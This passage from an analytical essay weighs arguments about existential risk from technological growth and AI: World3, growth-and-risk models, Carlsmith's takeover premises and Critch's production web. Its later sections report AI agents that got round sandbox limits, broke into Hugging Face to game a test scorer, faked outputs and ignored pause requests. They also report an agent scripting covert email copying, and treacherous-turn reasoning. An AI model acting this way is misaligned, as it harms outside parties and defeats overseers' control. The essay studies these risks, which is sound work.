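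The physics here is more certain than on any of the other routes, but the growth is uncertain, and Balbi and Lingam warn that a constant rate may not be realistic. Linear growth fits the energy record just as well, and it would put the first degree of warming thousands of years away. Unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat does not build up from year to year, so halving energy use would halve the heating. The calculation is a good argument that energy use on Earth cannot grow exponentially for another thousand years, but it gives little reason to expect a catastrophe, because people would have centuries to notice the warming and could stop it by using less energy.

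Some researchers look for evidence in the fact that people have not observed other civilisations. Likavčan discusses a proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that none has lasted long enough to spread across the galaxy because exponential growth is unsustainable. But people would also observe none if life were rare, or if civilisations had chosen to stop growing rather than collapsed. Haqq-Misra and Baum infer only a "greater-than-zero chance" that unsustainable growth is the cause.

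### World3

World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), is the best-known attempt to combine several routes in one calculation. Donella Meadows and colleagues built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term problems. It simulates population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

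In the standard run, industry uses up the richest ores and fuels first. The remaining deposits cost more to extract, so a growing share of investment goes into mining and less is left to replace worn-out factories and farm machinery. Industrial output peaks in the early twenty-first century and then falls. Food and health care decline with it, and eventually the population does too. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the initial resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution then cut food production and caused a collapse. Collapse did not occur in runs where people limited both births and industrial growth early enough.

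Much of the danger comes from delays. Pollution takes years to do its damage, and a population keeps growing for decades after birth rates fall, so by the time people see that they have passed a limit, they are already well beyond it.

Graham Turner compared the model with data from 1970 to 2000 in a 2008 paper and found that the data matched the standard run well. Gaya Herrington used more recent data in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) and found the closest match with two other runs. One has more resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. In the other, technology improves fast enough to prevent a steep collapse, although growth still stops. *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), by Arjuna Nebel and colleagues, refitted the model to data up to 2022 and again produced a collapse.

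World3's match with past data is weak evidence that the collapse will happen. The runs that Herrington compared hardly differ before about 2020, so data from those years can't show which of them the world is following. World3 also treats the whole world as one economy, with no separate countries that could help or attack one another, and gives it a fixed stock of non-renewable resources that no discovery can enlarge during a run. The model demonstrates well that growth with delayed limits can overshoot, but the real limits and delays may differ from those in the model. In the runs that end in collapse, billions of people are still alive in 2100.

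### Anthropocene traps

Peter Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues (2023) took a broader approach in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, borrowing the idea of an evolutionary trap, in which an animal follows a cue that used to help it but no longer does. Newly hatched turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest horizon, which used to lead them to the sea but can now lead them to a hotel. Similarly, planting farmland with only a few high-yielding crops has fed billions of people, but it leaves them exposed to any pest or drought that strikes those crops.

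The study names 14 such traps for humanity. They include growth for its own sake, lock-in to existing infrastructure, chemical pollution, technologies that threaten human existence, and technological autonomy. The researchers judged that 12 of the 14 could already be at an advanced stage, where they become hard to reverse. They also judged that 45% of the interactions between pairs of traps make matters worse and only 3% make them better.

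If this is right, treating the five routes as separate understates the danger, because one problem makes others more likely. For instance, a food shortage caused by climate change could start a war, which could stop work on cutting emissions. But the percentages come from experts sorting and rating problems as a group, not from measurements of how often one trap has worsened another. People who set out to list traps may also overlook links that dampen them. The study is more useful for identifying possible connections than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

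### Simulated collapses

In April 2026, Blanco and colleagues published simulations of ten possible futures over 1,000 years. The futures come from a set of scenarios that Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis described as projections rather than predictions in an earlier *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* paper (2025). All ten assume that humans have not gone extinct.

Each simulated society starts with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades, recovers part of its original stock and starts again. Blanco and colleagues ran each of the ten scenarios 200 times with slightly different numbers. In seven of them, society collapsed in every run.

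This result follows almost directly from the input numbers, however alarming it sounds. The time until resources run out is the starting stock divided by yearly use.

| Scenario | Years until resources run out | Yearly chance of disaster | Runs with a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age; Out of Eden | Never | 0 | None |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 | 0.05% | About a third |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 0.5% | All |
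| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | 0 | All |
| Ouroboros | 615 | 0 | All |
| Wild West | 467 | 0.1% | All |
| Big Brother is Watching | 333 | 0.3% | All |
| Restoration | 267 | 0.1% | All |
| Living with the Land | 240 | 0 | All |

Six of the seven societies that always collapse would run out of resources within 1,000 years even without any disasters. The seventh, Sword of Damocles, has a 0.5% chance of disaster each year, so it has less than a 1% chance of surviving all 1,000 years. The two societies that never collapse use up no resources and face no disasters.

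Blanco and colleagues derived the numbers from the stories behind the scenarios, and they say that the values linking types of government to collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". Some of the choices are odd. Living with the Land is supposed to be a low-impact society, yet it has the highest yearly resource use of all and spends more than 60% of the time in collapse. They acknowledge as a limitation that better technology never reduces a society's resource use or opens up new supplies.

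The simulations are more useful for comparing precautions. In most of the collapsing scenarios, using resources more slowly and keeping more of them through a collapse made the largest difference. Where random disasters were the main problem, reducing their frequency mattered most. The simulations can't be used to study extinction, because the equations restart society after every collapse.

### After a collapse

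A collapse would lead to extinction only if every surviving group also died out. If 100 isolated groups each had a 90% chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Extinction is therefore very unlikely unless something reaches every group at once. Famine, disease and violence would kill many people after a worldwide grid failure, but the causes and the extent of the deaths would vary from group to group. The loss of the planet's water could reach everyone, and perhaps some inventions could too, such as a pathogen designed to spread slowly and kill late.

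Survivors might also fail to rebuild. People have already burned much of the coal and oil that lay close to the surface, so a second industrial revolution would have to start with poorer fuels. But survivors would find enormous quantities of refined metal in the ruins, and they could learn from books and machines. Blanco and colleagues point to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, which holds over a million seed samples, and to Lewis Dartnell's work on the minimum knowledge needed to restart industry. They add that stored knowledge is of little use if its finders can't interpret it. No one has seen a worldwide industrial society collapse, so estimates of its chances of recovery are mostly guesswork. Still, survivors might have hundreds of thousands of years to try, so it is hard to be confident that they would never succeed.

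Humanity could also permanently lose its prospects without a collapse, while factories and power stations kept running. Bostrom's proposed protection against black balls includes much stronger world government and, in the extreme case, constant surveillance of everyone. He acknowledges that such powers could support a tyranny. Like any singleton that went bad, it would have no rivals to end it.

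## The view that faster growth makes the world safer

Some writers agree that technology reinforces its own growth, and they welcome that growth. They think it leaves people healthier, richer and better able to deal with danger, so slowing it would be riskier. The writer Kevin Kelly and the investor Marc Andreessen base their arguments mostly on what technology has done for people so far. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use a mathematical model of extinction risk.

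### Kelly's technium

Kelly, who helped to launch the magazine *Wired*, published *What Technology Wants* in 2010. He calls the whole system of tools, ideas and culture the "technium", and it closely resembles Haff's technosphere. At the book's launch, recorded in *What Technology Wants* (Kelly and Myers, 2010), he said that about 1,000 other technologies had to exist before anyone could make his mobile phone. He thinks these technologies together form a kind of organism with slight but growing autonomy, which "wants" things only as a plant wants light. In *Humans are the sex organs of technology* (Kelly, 2008), he argues that such a system can have its own agenda even though it depends on people, just as human minds depend on bodies.

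In Kelly's view, the technium continues trends that began long before humans, towards greater complexity, diversity and energy use. Gram for gram, more energy flows through a sunflower than through the sun, and more still through a computer chip. A trend isn't good just because it is old, so he needs a separate argument for welcoming this one. He says people can use a new technology for harm about as easily as for good, but it also gives them a choice they didn't have before, and that choice makes it slightly good overall. If people create a tenth of a percent more than they destroy each year, the surplus compounds, doubling what they have in almost 700 years. He concludes that people have a duty to increase the amount of technology in the world. He argues that Mozart's talent would have been lost if he had been born before the piano, and that others alive today may need instruments that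 nobody has invented.

This argument works only if new choices leave the old ones in place. Kelly says anyone can still live like a caveman or join the Amish, and that few people want to. But someone who would rather not own a car may have little choice once the local shops have moved to the motorway. One person's new option can also take away other people's options, as a cheap method of making a deadly virus would. Kelly observes that technologies hardly ever go extinct, and he counts this as a benefit because old options remain available, but weapons remain available too.

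His view still allows that people can steer individual technologies. He says the insecticide DDT caused havoc when farmers sprayed it over cotton fields but saves lives when people use small amounts around houses to prevent malaria. This change in use took deliberate decisions, such as the American government's ban on most uses in 1972.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, posted in October 2023, Andreessen describes a "techno-capital machine" in which markets and inventions drive each other's growth without end. He admits that machines take some decisions away from people, but thinks the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. He holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. He says ideas such as "existential risk" and "sustainability" have demoralised society, and that slowing AI down will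 cause deaths.

His best point is that delay also has victims. If a treatment that would save 100,000 people a year arrives five years late, 500,000 people die who could have been saved, and hardly any of them can be identified. This is a good reason to hurry when the possible harm is limited, but a poor one when the worst outcome is one from which nobody recovers, because no later gains could offset the loss.

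Andreessen's own targets show why the difference matters. He wants to raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000. Haff estimates that a world consuming at the North American rate would use 68 TW, so Andreessen's target comes to 68,000 TW, more than half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 34 degrees. Andreessen could reply that much of this energy would be used off Earth, since he also imagines 50 billion people settling other planets, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023).

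### The record of human welfare

Optimists can point to an impressive record. The figures below come from the United Nations, the World Bank and the disaster database EM-DAT, except life expectancy in 1900, which historians estimated.

| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | About 32 years in 1900 | 73 years in 2024 |
| Share of people living on less than $3 a day | About 43% in 1990 | About 10% in 2025 |
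| Deaths from natural disasters | About 500,000 a year in the 1920s | About 86,000 in 2023 and 17,000 in 2024 |

The poverty line allows for differences in prices between countries and over time. Disaster deaths have fallen even more per person than in total, because the world's population has roughly quadrupled since the 1920s.

Economic growth accounts for much of the fall in poverty, most obviously in China. It has contributed less to longer lives. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the increase in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines and antibiotics, which poor countries could adopt without first becoming rich. This supports Kelly's enthusiasm for technology more than it supports the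 idea that wealth itself makes people safe.

The record is also weak evidence about rare, extreme risks. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from the death rates of a single year, so the figure would be just as high on the eve of a nuclear war. Even if the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe had been 1% in every year since 1945, people would have had a 44% chance of avoiding one for all 81 years, and welfare figures would then be much the same as they are now.

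Kelly's surplus argument has the same weakness. If people gain 0.1% a year but also face a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything, the expected gain is zero. He offers no evidence that the risk is lower.

### How growth could lower the total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) addresses these rare risks directly, developing an argument from an earlier paper of the same title (Aschenbrenner, 2020). Trammell and Aschenbrenner define the hazard rate as the chance per year that human activity causes an existential catastrophe. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, and the chance of never having such a catastrophe is e^(−X).

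If the hazard rate stays fixed above zero, X grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. A society that stopped all technological change while its hazard rate was 0.1% a year would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. If the hazard depends only on which technologies exist, and people will pass through every stage of technology anyway, then passing through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves the risk from it.

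This doesn't explain why later stages would be safer. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring in policy:

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. The share they consume is x, and the rest goes to safety, including income they give up by banning dangerous products. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. If A doubles and x halves, people consume as much as before and the hazard falls by half. Growth can reduce the hazard in this way, without reducing consumption, whenever β is greater than α.

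Whether people would give up consumption for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with γ (gamma). Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, at which doubling people's consumption makes each further dollar worth about a third as much to them. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it needs the income. As it gets richer, the next dollar matters less and staying alive to enjoy the rest matters more, so it spends a growing share on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after the economist Simon Kuznets, who described a similar rise and fall in inequality. In this version of the model, survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1.

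In their simulation, the hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump equal to ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These numbers illustrate the model and are not a forecast. The 0.1% matches a figure Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and they chose some of the other values to give a clear picture. With these values, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

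### When the conclusion reverses

An example with invented figures shows how much the source of the danger matters. Suppose technology passes through two stages, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year in the first and 0.5% a year in the second. At the normal pace each stage lasts 50 years, and after both the world is safe. The table gives the chance of survival if technology develops at half, normal or double pace.

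| Where the danger comes from | Half pace | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing technologies, until growth brings safety | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Existing technologies, until safeguards arrive in year 100 at any pace | 90% | 74% | 67% |
| New inventions, each with a fixed risk | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| New inventions, which are riskier when they come close together | 86% | 74% | 55% |

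The top row shows the case for faster growth. In the second row, the safeguards depend on something that growth doesn't speed up, such as a treaty that takes a century to negotiate. Doubling the pace of growth then starts the dangerous stage 25 years earlier but doesn't end it any sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example, in which safeguards improve on a fixed schedule and faster growth reduces the chance of survival to zero.

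In the model, people who are going to pass through the peak in risk anyway do better to pass through it quickly, however high it is. This contradicts a forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, which suggests that the argument fails if the peak is high enough. The height does matter if people could use extra time to lower the peak or avoid it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well reduce the risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything at once.

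The last two rows cover danger that comes from change itself, as in Bostrom's urn. In both, stopping all development would be safest. The bottom row covers the case where doubling the pace of development makes each year four times as dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

Good policy could soften that result. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the pace raised to some power. Without a policy response, faster growth increases the total risk whenever the power is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that with the best possible policy, in a society that already spends on safety, faster growth increases the total risk only if the power exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values from their simulation. But this assumes that the same safety spending protects against every experiment under way. That is true of testing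 sewage for new viruses, but not of protective equipment, because each laboratory needs its own. They acknowledge that the model overemphasises this kind of shared protection.

A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, takes this to mean that people can outrun risk. However, a positive growth rate may still be lower than today's. Nobody has measured how much risk existing and new technologies each add, but suppose that at today's pace existing ones add 0.05 to the cumulative risk and new ones add 0.25, and that doubling the pace halves the first number and doubles the second. The safest pace is then a little under half of today's. If the two numbers are 0.20 and 0.10 instead, the safest pace is about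 40% faster than today's.

### Whether wealth buys safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth reduces risk largely because it brings forward severe regulation of dangerous technologies. They point out that their paper does not support calls for hardly any regulation, and they mention Andreessen's manifesto as one that might be read as such a call. Andreessen also favours growth, but he objects to much of what makes it safe in their model.

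There is good evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the data are consistent with a predicted "pivot to safety". American emissions of sulphur dioxide peaked in the early 1970s and have since fallen by more than 90%, although the economy has grown several times larger. But much of the harm from sulphur dioxide, like that from leaded petrol, fell on the country that emitted it. Most of the harm from a country's carbon dioxide falls on other countries, and world carbon dioxide emissions were still setting records in the mid-2020s.

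The model has a single planner who decides for everyone, which avoids this problem. Real governments face rivals and can end up in a multipolar trap. A commenter on the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how much people consume. Wealth should ease competition between countries for income, because extra income matters less to people who already have plenty. It does much less to ease competition for security, because a rich country has at least as much to lose from defeat as a poor one.

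Nuclear weapons are the clearest test of this view, and wealth explains little of the fall in their numbers. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Most of the reduction followed arms treaties and the end of the Cold War, and Russia dismantled thousands of warheads in the 1990s while its economy was shrinking. The nine nuclear-armed states, several of them among the richest countries in history, spent about $100 billion on these weapons in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically to reduce existential risk. They think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out regulation and work that also prevents smaller disasters. But even a figure a hundred times higher would be only a tenth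 of what the nine states spend on nuclear weapons.

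## The view that the danger lies in particular AI systems

The argument about AI takeover depends on a machine having aims of its own, whereas waste, blackouts and arms races can do damage without one. According to this argument, people may build an AI system that plans better than they do, pursues something its makers never wanted, and takes power from humans to get it. The danger would come from one or a few products, so the makers could in principle prevent it by training the system differently, testing it better or keeping it out of use.

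### The premises

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that most goals give a system reasons to acquire resources and to stay switched on. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this concern into a chain of premises and put a probability on each. In simplified form, the argument is:

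1. People will build AI systems that are better than humans at planning and at other skills that bring power, such as research and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Power helps with many different goals, so some of these systems will seek it.
4. One such system, or several together, could succeed in taking control from humans.
5. Humans would never get control back.

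Carlsmith bases the first premise mainly on demand. He expects firms and armies to want systems that make and carry out plans, because most valuable work involves doing so. He also cites Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, with modern processors, which run at about 2 billion cycles a second. But speed alone does not make a good planner, and Carlsmith warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a given task.

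In the second premise, a chess program has the "goal" of winning in the sense that when its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. Such a goal need not involve consciousness or ill will. Carlsmith looks for unintended but competent behaviour, like that of an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation. Such goals can arise because developers train a system by rewarding something they can measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a program learned to hit the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

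A small example shows the reasoning behind the third premise. Suppose a system can bring about four outcomes, one of which is that it gets switched off, and its goal ranks them in random order. Being switched off ranks first a quarter of the time, so the system does better by staying on under three-quarters of possible goals. With 100 outcomes, the share is 99%. Mathematicians have proved more general results of this kind, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges their use in the takeover argument. The example also overlooks that developers do not pick goals at random and can train a system to accept being switched off. Even if a system prefers to stay on, that preference is not by itself a reason to take over. The premise is more convincing for a system with an open-ended task, since money, information and computing power help with nearly everything.

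To support the fourth premise, some writers point out that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also could not influence how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

Carlsmith's own probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true, show where he had most doubt.

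| Carlsmith's premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power, doing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
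| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% would give nearly 12%, so moderate changes of opinion can more than double the result. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls such numbers subjective and highly unstable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more certain. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, they cannot choose what the systems end up pursuing. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 30 governments backed, is more cautious. It found that existing systems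 show early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at a level that would let them do so, and that experts disagree widely about what would happen later.

### An agent that resists correction

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. A capable AI system with the wrong goal might work against the people trying to correct it, because correction would keep it from achieving that goal. Engineers can study and repair a failing power grid without facing such opposition.

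*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misalignment, where an AI system pursues the wrong goal, from systemic risks, which can arise without any single system behaving badly. Haff's technosphere belongs with the systemic risks, as does the slow loss of human influence to many well-behaved machines. The distinction matters most for the remedy. If one model behaves dangerously, its developer can investigate which part of its training caused this, retrain the model or stop running it, but nobody can shut down the technosphere.

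The argument usually includes a decisive event. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak system cooperates so that its makers won't correct it, then acts against them once it is strong enough to win. Carlsmith relies less on a sudden change, since in his version many smaller seizures of power by different systems can add up to a permanent loss.

He also shows that a "system" need not be a single program. Suppose one program predicts a company's earnings, a second proposes plans to raise them, a third checks whether the plans are legal and a fourth divides up the work. None of them has the goal of running the company, but together they do a chief executive's job. Somebody still assembled this arrangement and could take it apart, which is not true of the world economy.

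### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified tasks, but no public example of a system seeking power against its makers' wishes. Events in 2026 provided some of the missing evidence.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had set them up to work without internet access. The agents got round the restrictions, exchanged messages through a shared internal service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that about 1,200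 agents used the service to exchange messages and 700 joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents soon found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers found this way. Greenblatt reports that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

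This is strong evidence for the second premise. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, and the agents pursued a passing mark by other means. Some agents wrote in their recorded reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then went ahead, so ignorance of the rules does not explain it. Malice does not explain it either. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

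The third premise also has some support. The agents collected passwords and control over other computers because these were useful for passing the test, and some dropped their own tasks to gather access that might help the group. But their goal was a test score, and Greenblatt found they were rarely motivated to deceive humans. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked outputs, but the ones the investigators saw were easy to spot.

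Evidence for the fourth premise is much thinner. The agents broke into two companies' systems, including OpenAI's own, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. But after a security alert on 19 July, staff began stopping the tests, and they connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then locked away the main model involved. The agents had also got in each other's way and ignored one another's requests to pause. A takeover would require a system to keep control after people had noticed and tried to remove it, and nothing like that happened. The incident does not support the fifth premise, since people regained control.

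OpenAI's account fits the idea of a faulty product that can be fixed through training. The company found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced them. But it also found that agents adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A developer testing each agent alone might have missed this.

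Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from OpenAI, which supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts. METR and Redwood took no payment, but nearly all their data covered one week, and they did not check OpenAI's report. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would work.

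### Later incidents and risk ratings

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). It disclosed another four in October, including two that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed for months (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the claims, and quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

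Two days later OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company tentatively attributes the behaviour to training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. If this explanation is correct, the incident supports the second premise but also shows a problem with the remedy, because training that corrects one fault can introduce another.

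Developers' ratings of their own models bear mostly on the first premise. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. The rating is a company's judgement of its own product, and it is evidence of dangerous skill in one field, which is much narrower than the ability to plan better than people in general.

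Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is further evidence for the second premise, but also an example of the remedy working, since testing found the fault and the company held the model back. Outside researchers may make such tests more credible. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI is giving four research groups access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, although it can still withhold material.

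### The review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) doubt that the academic case for existential risk from AI is sound. They searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and narrowed the 233 entries they found to 81 papers. They concluded that many of these make bold, unsubstantiated claims.

One of their complaints is that a large share of the papers define dangerous AI by sentience or self-awareness, often without explaining how a machine would acquire either. That is a fair criticism of those papers, but it does not apply to Carlsmith's argument, which requires only systems that plan and act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were effective even though no one has shown that they have feelings.

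Bareis and colleagues object that numerical forecasts give guesses an air of objectivity, and this objection does apply to Carlsmith. Among the papers they reviewed, one suggests that a certain kind of AI agent could cut the risk to about 0.05%, while another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Estimates that far apart cannot come from any agreed method of measurement. Carlsmith's table is still useful for showing which premises he doubts, but it does not measure the danger.

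Bareis and colleagues also found that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, electricity, money and politics that AI depends on. This is their most important point, because it bears on the fourth premise. A system that took power from humans before machines could mine copper and repair transformers would soon lose its electricity supply. To avoid this, it would have to keep people working for it or wait until machines could do these jobs. Carlsmith says in a footnote that a more automated economy might increase the danger by giving a misaligned system machinery that runs without people.

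The review covers only indexed journals, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, so it leaves out many of the books and technical reports in which people have made the case most carefully. The search also took place almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. Eighty-one weak papers would show that a claim lacks good published support, not that it is false, so Bareis and colleagues go further than their evidence allows when they describe these futures as "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise.

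### When the first failure could be final

People who take the takeover argument seriously reply that a lack of proof is not very reassuring. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes, but as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. A good record would be only weak evidence of safety, as it is with nuclear war. After n releases of very powerful systems without a catastrophe, one could be 95% confident only that the risk per release is below about 3/n, so 300 safe releases would be compatible with a 1% risk each time.

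This reply justifies caution, but it does not show how likely a takeover is. Taken alone, it would justify equal caution about any disaster that nobody has ruled out. The takeover argument deserves more attention than most such fears because there is now evidence for its second premise and, to some extent, its third. That evidence does not support the later premises. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own support.

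The first failure need not be catastrophic. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and its staff could study what went wrong because the agents hid it poorly. If future failures are as visible, developers can keep learning from them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A system that can do this might behave well in every test and differently afterwards, so its developer would need evidence from inside the model, or would have to decide whether to release it without knowing how it would behave.

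## The view that AI would complete the loss of control

Some writers think people could lose control of society even if no AI system tried to seize power. Companies and governments would hand over one task after another to AI systems that did the work faster or more cheaply, until people had little influence left. This view treats AI as part of the technosphere, since the competition that would drive the handover already exists.

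### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) calls a process agent-agnostic if it tends to run its course no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Walkers can swap places without changing where the group is heading. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

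Critch fears that competition between companies works in a similar way. He illustrates this with a story about a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Technology firms sell software that studies a company's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that don't use the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.
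3. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. With robotic factories, they can eventually keep going without any outside suppliers.
4. They replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages. They also stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered.
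6. By the time people agree that the companies threaten their survival, they depend on them too much to stop them. The companies use up or ruin things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but no government can without a civil war.

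All three versions end the same way, and Critch attributes this to competition. The shared ending is weak evidence for that explanation, since he wrote all three. The stories do illustrate how repairing or shutting down one company's AI might not be enough, because a rival would take its place. Critch recommends building AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside and reducing the competitive pressure.

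The least convincing step is that companies would stop serving their owners. An AI manager that did what shareholders wanted would buy clean water for them as readily as it bought steel. One possible answer is that boards would gradually give up supervision to keep pace with competitors. The pressure to do this would depend on how much supervision slowed growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size and only one board reviews every major decision. If the reviews lower growth from 5% to 4% a year, the supervised company still has 45% of their combined size after 20 years. If they lower it from 20% to 10%, the supervised company has only 15%.

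Critch does not estimate this cost in the story. He later estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control in a way that leads to extinction, in a 2024 post quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Like Carlsmith's probabilities, this is a personal judgement.

### Why the economy has served people

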